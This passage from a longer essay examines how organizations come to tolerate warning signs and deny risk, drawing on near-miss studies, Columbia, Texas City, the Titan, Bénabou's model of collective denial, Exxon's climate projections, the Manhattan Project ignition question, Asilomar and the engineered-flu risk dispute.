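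A second set of experiments tested how people act after a near miss. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Across these experiments, people who knew of near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If insiders respond the same way, a survey that asks for a probability could miss the change, since an engineer might give the same number every year while taking more and more risks.

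A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. An engineer who reports that a joint's "backup ring held" may therefore reassure her managers, while one who reports of the same joint that "the main ring failed and only the backup was left" may alarm them.

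Outside the laboratory, a lucky escape does not always lead to complacency. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter looked for signs that the false alarm had made people less willing to evacuate for the second, Fran, and found none.

An organization also has to notice a near miss before it can learn from it. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied anomalies from two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety, and more likely to report them when it stressed the project's importance. So a drop in reports can mean that people have stopped looking for near misses, at a time when managers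 are most likely to take the drop as good news.

### Columbia and Texas City

NASA made a similar mistake with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. The design did not allow for foam to come off and hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. Many people at NASA knew what had happened with the O-rings but still got used to the foam loss.

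On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit, a procedure they had grown used to, when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2007 that BP's operators routinely filled the tower above the level in the written instructions, because too little liquid could damage other equipment. The tower was about 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only about the bottom ten feet, so operators could not tell how much liquid was inside once it rose past that point. Most start-ups in the previous five years had involved unusually high levels or pressures, and BP had not investigated them as near misses. The vent system had also released flammable vapour at least eight times between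 1994 and 2004.

The Board found that BP's managers had relied on the site's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. But a low rate of falls and cuts is weak evidence about explosions, which have different causes and are much rarer. Despite the low injury rate, three workers had died in accidents at the site in 2004 alone.

After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel surveyed workers at all five of BP's American refineries, and its results fitted MacKenzie's certainty trough, with managers more confident than operators. Operators may have been less confident because they had seen the near misses themselves, while managers had seen the injury statistics. Managers also had more to lose from admitting that a site was dangerous, so the survey can't show whether motive or knowledge explains the difference.

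The differences between sites are easier to interpret. The panel found an open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and a generally good one at Carson, in California, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Workers at Texas City might have answered more critically because of the explosion, but Toledo and Whiting had suffered no such disaster. All five refineries also belonged to the same company and had similar reasons to keep running. A financial stake in a plant evidently doesn't fix how openly people there talk about its dangers, and local managers can make a considerable difference. (The panel relied on interviews as well as the survey for its conclusions about each site.)

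### The Titan submersible

In June 2023 the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic and killed all five people aboard. The US Coast Guard concluded in a 2025 report that the deaths were preventable. It mainly blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection by the operator, OceanGate.

OceanGate's submersible, the Titan, had already reached the wreck of the Titanic several times when people aboard heard a loud bang as it surfaced from a dive in July 2022. Stockton Rush, who ran the company, attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. Sensors then recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure, which investigators later interpreted as a sign of damage. OceanGate did not investigate properly, and the Titan kept diving. This was especially serious because OceanGate had presented the sensors as a safeguard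 for a vessel that no independent body had certified.

Rush was piloting the Titan when it imploded. Staking his life on the hull is even stronger evidence of sincerity than the mortgage managers' house purchases. But the Coast Guard also found that OceanGate had avoided regulatory scrutiny for years. Rush may have avoided it because he thought inspectors were too cautious, or because he did not want to hear what they would find. Either way, no independent inspection tested his confidence, and he could treat the successful dives as a substitute.

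### How often tolerated warnings end harmlessly

These cases may make normalization look more dangerous than it is, because they all ended in disaster. Investigators who know that an O-ring failed will search the files for O-ring problems and find plenty. According to Vaughan, the shuttle had 60 million parts, and NASA expected some damage after every flight. The files on parts that never caused a disaster might contain similar waivers and reassuring analyses.

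Most tolerated warnings probably end harmlessly. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. On 14 of those flights, at least one booster O-ring had erosion, escaped gas or signs of heat, and all 14 shuttles returned safely. By the same arithmetic as before, though, 14 safe returns are too few to confidently rule out a nearly one-in-five chance of disaster on each such flight.

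Nobody seems to have measured what share of warnings across an industry turn out to be harmless. To do so, researchers would have to list anomalies when an organization first accepts them and follow every one, including the great majority that never appear in an accident report. Without such a study, it is hard to know how much weight to give an organization's tolerance of a warning sign.

A warning can also deserve attention even if it is very likely to be harmless. If an accident would cost $3 billion and one in 1,000 tolerated anomalies leads to one, each tolerated anomaly carries an expected loss of $3 million. A $1 million investigation that would reliably catch the dangerous anomaly is therefore worth doing every time, even though 999 out of 1,000 will find nothing. Managers who see those results may well conclude that the investigations are a waste of money.

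One way to judge such decisions without hindsight is to ask what the organization predicted when it accepted the anomaly. If an engineer says that erosion can't exceed a certain depth, her colleagues can check whether she understands the problem. Continuing may be reasonable while later damage stays within that limit, but once damage exceeds it, the argument for accepting the risk has failed, even if the vehicle returned safely. Thiokol's engineers found the 0.171 inches of O-ring erosion in June 1985, seven months before Challenger's last flight.

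## How denial spreads through an organization

A few engineers at Thiokol never got used to the damaged O-rings, but most of the people around them did. An organization's beliefs about a hazard depend partly on how its members respond to one another, and together they can settle on a belief that few of them would have reached alone.

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink. He had studied American foreign policy decisions, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and found a set of symptoms in those that ended disastrously. Members felt invulnerable and explained away warnings together. They pressured anyone who disagreed and kept their own doubts quiet, so everyone seemed to agree. Later researchers criticized his account of these episodes, but the idea caught on. Bénabou built his 2013 model to explain why some groups fall into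 denial while others face the facts, which a list of symptoms can't do.

### A shared project and a piece of bad news

In the model, the members of a group work on a joint project. At the start they all see the same signal about it, which is either good news or bad. Each member can accept bad news or explain it away, which costs some mental strain or the trouble of avoiding certain people and documents. Each then decides whether to carry on with the project or hold back. What a member eventually gets from it is

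U = θ[αe + (1−α)ē]

Here θ is the value of the project, which is lower after bad news and may be negative. The member's own effort, e, is 1 if she carries on and 0 if she holds back, and ē is the average effort of her colleagues. A share α of her outcome depends on her own effort, and the remaining 1−α depends on theirs.

Before the outcome arrives, she also feels anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread of what she expects. The model gives this a weight, s, and multiplies the real outcome by a discount factor, δ, because it comes later. Her total is then

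−(cost of denial) − (cost of effort) + s × (the U she expects) + δ × (the U she really gets)

Suppose α is 0.5, s is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. The project is worth 2 in good times and −1 in bad times, effort lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, and denial lowers it by 0.2. Bad news has arrived, and anyone who denies it is certain that times are good.

If nobody else is in denial, a realist holds back like everyone else and gets 0. A denier loses 0.2 to denial and 0.5 to effort. She expects the project to yield 2 because she thinks everyone saw good news and will carry on, and looking forward to this is worth 1.0 to her now. But she works alone on a bad project and gets −0.5, which counts as −0.45 and brings her total to −0.15.

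If everyone else is in denial, a realist still holds back but loses 0.5 because of what her colleagues do. Dreading that loss takes away 0.25 and the loss itself counts as 0.45, for a total of −0.70. A denier again gives up 0.7 and gains 1.0 from false hope, but this time she loses a full 1 from the project, which counts as 0.9, for a total of −0.60.

| | Nobody else denies | Everyone else denies |
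|---|---|---|
| She accepts the bad news | 0 | −0.70 |
| She denies it | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Her gain from denial | −0.15 | +0.10 |

With these numbers, a member is better off in denial once more than 60% of their colleagues are in denial. A group of realists therefore stays realistic, but so does a group in denial stay in denial, even though its members would all be better off if they faced the facts together.

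She loses 0.45 from the damage her colleagues do whether or not she sees it coming, so that loss doesn't affect her choice, but the dread does because only a realist feels it. Nobody in the model imitates anyone or gains by fitting in. Nor can anyone learn from a colleague's calm, since they have all seen the same signal. In a real company, a junior engineer may reasonably take comfort from a senior one who seems unworried, so uniform optimism can have innocent causes that Bénabou deliberately left out.

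The example may make denial look too easy, because it assumes that deniers fully believe their revised story. In Bénabou's main version, people know that they tend to explain away bad news, so they can't fully trust a reassuring memory. With the numbers above, collective denial would survive only if deniers were at least 93% sure that the news had been good. They could most easily be that sure if the project had excellent prospects at the start.

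### Why other people's mistakes have to hurt

In Bénabou's model, denial spreads only if colleagues who ignore bad news make things worse for you. He contrasts a bank that makes ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession, with firms such as Enron and Lehman Brothers, whose strategies could ruin almost everyone involved. At the bank, a colleague's misplaced enthusiasm does you some good, so the bad news is less frightening and you have less reason to deny it. At a firm like Enron, each colleague who presses on makes the bad news worse for you, which gives you more reason to deny it.

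When a hazard mainly threatens outsiders, everyone in an organization can deny it without being influenced by colleagues. Suppose that an accident would hurt the plant's neighbours, and that even in bad times the project is worth 0.5 to the people who work on it. A member would then gain 0.525 by denying the bad news alone and 0.40 by denying it along with everyone else. Both gains are positive, so each member would deny the danger whatever the others did. Replacing a few deluded managers would therefore do little, since the rest would go on denying it.

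Denial also spreads more easily when people's outcomes depend heavily on their colleagues' decisions. If those decisions determined 60% of a member's outcome instead of half, denial would start to benefit the member once 20% of colleagues were in denial. Bénabou expects the problem to be worst in close groups whose members can't easily leave, perhaps because their skills, reputations or pensions are tied to the firm. Companies often pay staff in shares to make them care about the firm's success, but on this model the shares can also make staff more susceptible to each other's denial.

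He thinks collective delusion is especially likely around new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster. Making the disaster worse does not always make people face the risk. In the original example, lowering the project's value in bad times from −1 to −2 would turn the gain from shared denial into a loss of 0.10, and a group in denial would start to acknowledge the danger. But if a member's own effort determined only 30% of her outcome, the same change would raise her gain from denial from 0.38 to 0.46. She can do little about the disaster, so seeing it clearly brings her mostly dread. Employees of a large company are often in that position.

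Denial can also spread among investors. Bénabou considers people who own an asset that is hard to sell, such as houses or mortgage securities, when bad news arrives. If other investors keep buying, the eventual crash will be deeper. A deeper crash makes it more expensive to join them, but it also increases the loss a realist must admit to on what he already owns. Denial spreads if the second effect is larger, as it tends to be when investors already hold a lot and can't add much more.

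### Taking beliefs from the top

Bénabou expects both denial and realism to spread from managers to workers, because people are most affected by denial in those whose decisions can hurt them most. Workers may lose their jobs if managers invest too optimistically, while managers lose little if workers try too hard.

The earlier table can describe a worker whose only colleague is his manager. He loses 0.15 by denying bad news if she accepts the news, and gains 0.10 if she denies it, so he does what she does. If his effort has a weight of only 0.05 in her outcome, his denial adds 0.025 to her gain, which will rarely change her mind, and only if she is already wavering. Bénabou extends the argument to dictators, who can rely partly on people telling themselves that the regime they must live under is not so bad.

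The survey of BP's refineries only partly fits the model. The model predicts that operators would share their managers' confidence, and they did not, although it also assumes that everyone sees the same warnings. The apparent influence of local managers fits the model better.

### Why a group protects dissent and then silences it

Someone in a group in denial may try to bring the bad news back to everyone's attention. If the others have already committed their effort, knowing the truth can no longer help them and only spoils their hopes, so they may refuse to listen or, as Bénabou puts it, try to "kill the messenger". Even when they could still change course, people who value hope enough will prefer not to know. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

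The same people may want to protect dissenters if asked before any news arrives. The example shows why when the weight on anticipation rises from 0.5 to 1 and good news comes 90% of the time. Members who know their group explains away bad news are then only 90% sure that any good news is real.

When bad news comes, each member of the group in denial gets a payoff of 0.1, against 0 if they had all accepted the news, so none of them will welcome a dissenter. But when good news comes, each gets 3.0, against 3.3 in a group that could trust it. On average, denial leaves each member 0.26 worse off. Bénabou concludes that, wherever members' denial harms their colleagues, a group that understands its own habits does best to commit in advance to whistle-blower protections or an official devil's advocate. These make bad news more likely to resurface, so members have less reason to deny it in the first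 place.

The case for protecting dissenters depends on members suspecting that they might be in denial. Members who never suspected it would enjoy good news fully, and with these numbers they would do slightly better on average by staying deluded. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the group. A plant's neighbours get none of the pleasure of false hope and may suffer most of the damage, so they have reason to want stronger protection for dissenters than the staff would choose. The timing of a company's rules also matters, because rules drafted during a crisis will come from people who already have bad news they want to avoid hearing.

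### Testing whether ignorance is catching

Bénabou wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. He pointed to suggestive cases, such as mortgage managers' house purchases before the crash. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company shares, and most never moved the money, though they could have at almost any time. That suggests they trusted the company, although people often neglect their pensions. It doesn't show that employees became confident because their colleagues were.

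In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) directly tested a closely related prediction, that avoiding advance information is contagious when the avoidance harms others. They put 465 participants into 17 groups and told them that, at the end of the session, everyone in a group would hear either silence or a series of distressing screams. Each participant could find out immediately which it would be, or wait. Each person who chose to find out lowered the volume of any screams by about two points out of 100 for the whole group. Participants paid nothing to find out and helped everyone in their group by doing so, so the only obvious reason to wait was to avoid the dread.

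The researchers told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier session had chosen to wait, and told the others that 20% had. Participants who heard the higher figure expected more of their own group to wait (59% against 37%), and more of them waited themselves (33% against 24%). The difference in how many waited is only just statistically significant, but it grew when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

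Participants also predicted how happy they would feel while waiting if they learned that the screams were coming, and if they learned that no screams were coming. People who expected many others to stay ignorant thought the bad news would feel worse, but they felt no differently about the good news. Simple conformity should not produce that pattern, because someone who just wants to do what others do has no reason to find bad news in particular more painful.

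Individual participants differed widely. Asked what they would do for each possible share of ignorant colleagues, about 42% always chose to know and just under 9% always chose to wait. About 40% let it depend on the others, but only half of these became more likely to wait as more of the others did, while the other half became less likely to. Sonderegger and colleagues suggest that this second half may judge outcomes against a reference point. If so many others stay ignorant that the outlook is already terrible, bad news adds little pain, but learning that there will be no screams would be a great relief.

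A small change in the mix of people in a group can greatly change how many of them stay ignorant. In simulations, Sonderegger and colleagues started with groups made up entirely of people who stay ignorant when others do, then replaced some with people who always avoid information. Typically, 22% of members stayed ignorant when these replacements made up 10% of the group, and all members did when the share was 20%. A company can hardly know which side of such a threshold it is on, and two companies that hire very similar people could end up with opposite cultures.

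Reher, Götz and colleagues (2026) also found in *Does ignorance love company?* that when participants could share information, a public-spirited minority did so, but other people made less effort to inform themselves. An engineer who assumes that someone else is reading the test reports may stop reading them without being in denial.

In these experiments people avoid finding something out, whereas in Bénabou's main model they have seen bad news and explain it away. Several of his other predictions appear to be untested, including that denial limits itself when other people's optimism is helpful, that it spreads from leaders to subordinates, and that groups protect dissent beforehand and punish it afterwards. The first would be easy to test with the screams, by having each person who stays ignorant lower the volume instead of raising it.

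### When bad news stays with the person who has it

In a real organization, one person often sees a warning first and has to decide whether to mention it, whereas Bénabou assumes that everyone sees it. In *Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion* (2024), Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval gave people in laboratory teams feedback on their own performance and let them share it with their teammates. Participants shared good news more often than bad. Their teammates did not allow enough for this and became too confident in the team. The weaker teams then made worse investment decisions on bets that depended on their ability.

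A manager can be misled about risk without anyone making up a number, if engineers report bad results less often than good ones. Suppose ten engineers each test a component, and five find a fault. All five with good results report them, but only two of the five with bad results do. Their manager hears about seven tests, 71% of which went well, when the true figure is 50%. If she knows that ten engineers ran tests, she can ask about the other three. If she doesn't, she will sincerely believe the 71% figure.

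Silence can leave an executive sincerely confident, as can an engineer's report that loses its reservations on the way to the board. But some of his staff may know the truth, whereas in shared denial there is nobody left to ask. The participants in the laboratory stayed silent only to hide a poor performance. An employee who knows of a hazard may also stay silent to avoid annoying a manager or delaying a product, so silence at work could be more common than the experiment suggests.

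Talking to others does not reliably correct self-serving beliefs. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, showed people who had taken an intelligence test where someone with a similar score thought they ranked. People responded unevenly to these beliefs, and their initial bias grew much worse, which did not happen when they received objective information instead. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue (2025), in *Are more heads more motivated than one?*, found that groups who discussed a question shifted further towards the self-serving answer than individuals did, and became less accurate.

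But *Are Biases Contagious?* (Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which conversation reduced motivated beliefs even among people with the same bias. The benefit disappeared if participants had already seen a range of outside opinions, perhaps because they could then pick one that suited them. Together, these results give no general reason to expect a meeting to correct a team's optimism. The contrast Oprea and Yuksel found suggests that a team would do better to circulate raw test results than its members' opinions of them.

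### Exxon knew

An organization can also understand a danger well and tell the public something else. The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, studied global warming from the 1970s. According to the news site YubaNet, internal documents that came to light in 2015 suggest that its scientists had told executives about dangerous human-caused warming since at least 1977.

Supran and colleagues (2023) compared projections by ExxonMobil's scientists, including some from 1982 that the company had labelled "proprietary", with the temperatures that followed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023), a summary of the work, reports that most of the projections were accurate, and at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. The company's scientists also correctly rejected a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming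 would first become detectable. They made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon people could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

The company said something different in public. In a 2023 press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew decades ago about climate change*, Supran said that the company's public statements had exaggerated uncertainties, criticized climate models and pretended not to know when warming would be measurable, or whether it ever would be. A news report, *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, says the company also bought advertisements in major publications suggesting that scientists disagreed and understood the climate poorly. The report includes ExxonMobil's reply that its understanding of climate science had developed along with that of other scientists. That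 may well be true, but it makes the advertisements harder to defend, because Supran says the company kept stressing doubt until at least the early 2010s.

The difference between Exxon's private records and its public claims suggests that the claims were strategic. If people inside the company had shared the denial, it should have distorted the internal projections too, much as Lehman's analysts gave too little weight to a fall in house prices. Exxon's projections show no such distortion, so working for a company with an enormous stake in the answer evidently doesn't always bias technical work, at least where outsiders are modelling the same thing and can expose a mistake.

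The records are less informative about individual executives. Supran says the company made its claims about doubt "in full awareness" that its own science contradicted them. But a company can hold accurate projections while the people who approve its advertisements disbelieve them or have never read them closely. An executive who had spent his career in oil had strong reasons to prefer the few scientists who saw no problem. If some executives convinced themselves this way, the public statements were partly sincere, but the executives would still have little excuse, because better information was available within the company.

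Protecting dissent would probably not have helped much at Exxon, because its scientists had already delivered the bad news within the company. People outside the company needed access to the projections.

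## How laboratory researchers judge the risk of their own experiments

Some laboratory researchers create the hazard themselves, whereas Exxon's scientists studied a danger that other people created by burning oil. Before the experiment, these researchers may be the only people who know enough to estimate the hazard.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and if enough of it stayed in the air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did some calculations and judged this extremely unlikely.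 But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out before they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a classified report a year after the test. A fire in the air can sustain itself only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They therefore calculated

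safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

and the reaction dies out wherever this is above 1. When they were unsure of something, they assumed the worst. For example, they let nitrogen nuclei react far more easily than anyone expected. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced by Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, says that the factor still never fell below about 1.6. It came that close to 1 only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind could make the air.

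Unlike NASA's managers, who relaxed their standards until the shuttle's engines passed, these physicists made their test harder to pass. Later work supported their conclusion. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that group reached essentially the same conclusion. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then measured the fusion rates and found them lower than the report had assumed. In this case the insiders gave a low estimate of the risk because they knew more.

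The physicists may have remembered being more certain than they were. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that the idea of the bomb igniting the atmosphere was "absolute nonsense" and that it had not crossed his mind during the test. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject and was playing down concerns that people still had in 1945. In October of that year, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and admitting past uncertainty made his current confidence sound better founded.

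Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they overlooked something. If they did, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, or 1,000 times the calculated figure. Most of that risk comes from the possibility of error, which is hard for the people who did the calculation to judge. Teller and his colleagues acknowledged this problem and recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

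Compton is often credited with setting a limit on the risk he would accept. The figure comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him, and later writers disagree about it. Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. According to Nautilus, he decided in advance that the project should go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million, and Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also gives three in a million. The higher figure is nine times the lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the higher figure implies an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives and the lower one fewer than 800, not counting future generations.

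It isn't clear that either number came from a calculation. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, and does not give a probability. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations, and Wiescher and Langanke report that in Compton's own book, he and Oppenheimer simply concluded that they needed more experiments. The famous threshold is therefore poor evidence of how much risk the physicists thought they were taking.

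### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

Many scientists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, the Germans had evidently given up on building one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Joseph Rotblat explains that he then saw no reason to stay at Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

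Rotblat asked why others with the same original motive did not leave. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

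Only some of these reasons look like motivated reasoning. The scientists who feared for their careers had not changed their minds about the project, so they were acting against their own judgement. Those who accepted the argument about Japan may have been looking for a new reason to continue work they enjoyed. But people were still dying in the war, and someone who had never worked on the bomb could have found the argument convincing. The curious scientists put off the question until after the test, when refusing to take part could no longer have prevented a working bomb.

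Rotblat recalled these conversations after 40 years, many of which he had spent campaigning against nuclear weapons. Security officers had also forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he relied on what colleagues had told him earlier or long afterwards. Those colleagues may not have known their own motives well. His own departure is better evidence of what he believed, because he suffered for it. Intelligence officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he later gave up his line of research for medical physics. Even so, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

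### Asilomar

In the 1970s molecular biologists warned that their own experiments could be dangerous, then said within a few years that the danger had been exaggerated. Their critics could reasonably suspect that the biologists had changed their minds because they did not want the government to regulate them.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from different species, a technique later known as recombinant DNA. His laboratory was considering putting DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the controversy, Berg was indignant but decided against the experiment. Two years later other researchers found a much easier way to combine genes. Scientists began calling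 Berg for materials to do what he described as "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the dangers.

Many of these researchers had trained as chemists and had little experience handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that they transferred virus cultures by sucking them into a glass tube plugged with cotton to protect the mouth. At a safety meeting in 1973, a Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead might include people who had no part in the experiments and would get none of the fame.

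In July 1974 Berg, Watson and nine others asked scientists worldwide to postpone the recombinant DNA experiments that most worried the group, and everyone complied. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued its own rules in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the highest level of containment required airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

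The table compares what scientists knew with the legal threat they faced each time opinion shifted.

| Change | Evidence at the time | Threat of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before Asilomar, Watson regrets the moratorium | Very little, since the most worrying experiments had stopped | Some scientists already feared restrictions |
| February 1978, Berg drafts a letter withdrawing the 1974 warning | More than 250 studies, with no sign of harm | Congress had seen 16 separate bills by that year |
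| Late 1978 to 1980, the NIH relaxes its rules | Further experience with altered bacteria | The main Senate bill had lost its sponsor's support |
| 1995, Berg and a fellow organizer look back | Millions of experiments | Most such research was unregulated |

There were hardly any new data to explain Watson's change of mind. He may never have been very worried. Distillations says he had suggested the Asilomar meeting partly to limit the delay to research. At the meeting he complained that nobody could measure the risks, which was as good a reason for caution as for going ahead.

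Berg had better grounds. In an unpublished 1978 draft, he noted that altered bacteria competed poorly with ordinary ones, that nature could produce similar combinations of genes, and that almost all infectious disease experts agreed the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not settle in a normal human gut. These facts bore on how an accident was supposed to happen. By comparison, the record of 250 studies without harm was, like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, weak evidence about rare disasters. It could not confidently rule out a 1.2% chance of disaster in each study.

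The agreement of infectious disease experts matters because few of the people who had raised the alarm shared their expertise. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) says that assessing the risk often required knowledge of bacteria and epidemics that the participants probably lacked. Berg knew more about splicing genes than almost anyone, but he had to learn from others what the spliced bacteria would do in a human gut. His estimate of the risk fell partly because he and his colleagues had asked specialists in the hazard, who had less to gain from the research.

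The same draft argued that legislation would create a costly bureaucracy and hold back medical research. In January 1979 Berg told a senator that society now had more to fear from government interference in science than from recombinant DNA. He had spent years travelling to hearings and wanted to get back to his laboratory, so he had a motive to conclude that the danger was small. His dislike of the bills can't account for the evidence about bacteria, but it may have made him quicker to accept that evidence or more confident in it. The record doesn't show by how much.

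Fear of regulation may also have made the scientists sound more worried in 1975 than they were. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Berg as warning the meeting that the government might impose standards if the recommendations looked self-serving. "We must start high and work down," he said. If the first rules were stricter than the scientists privately thought necessary, their beliefs changed less over the next few years than their public position did. Lawyers at the meeting had also frightened them by explaining that they could be personally liable for an accident. This gave even scientists who thought an accident unlikely a reason to favour strict rules.

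Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that nobody had documented a public health hazard from the technology after 20 years. Both organized the Asilomar meeting, so they may not be impartial, but their claim would be easy to disprove if it were false. The scientists who saw no danger in 1975 turned out to be right, although they had little evidence at the time. Grace notes that the precautions still led to useful improvements in laboratory safety.

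### The dispute over engineered flu

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape and start a pandemic.

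The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated that risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with American high-containment laboratories working with dangerous germs, which had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of outbreaks suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a wide epidemic. So the yearly chance that one laboratory would cause a pandemic was

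0.2% × 5% = 0.01% at the low end

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% at the high end

or roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Because such a virus might kill a very large number of people, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory did the work.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that the recorded infections did not involve viruses, and that the figures did not allow for the precautions at his laboratory. Its staff received flu vaccines, for example, and could take antiviral drugs and go into isolation after an exposure. He concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate about 3 million to 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

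The accident record can explain very little of this gap. Even if there had been no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a true infection rate of 0.15% a year would produce that result about one time in 20, so the record can't rule out a rate almost as high as the one Lipsitch and Inglesby used. To reach his estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years, Fouchier had to assume that his laboratory's safeguards were extremely effective in combination.

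Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can understate the risk, because one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose antiviral drugs, isolation and contact tracing each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if a worker doesn't notice one exposure in 20, nobody will use any of the three safeguards in those cases, so all three will fail about one time in 20, or 50 times as often. Laboratories do make mistakes without noticing them. In early 2014, a flu laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, whose staff discovered the problem.

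Lipsitch and Inglesby also questionably assumed that the engineered virus would spread well among people. Nobody could test this safely, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread well among people. If the engineered virus had only a one in 100 chance of doing so, their estimate would fall by a factor of 100 but would still be at least 30,000 times higher than Fouchier's.

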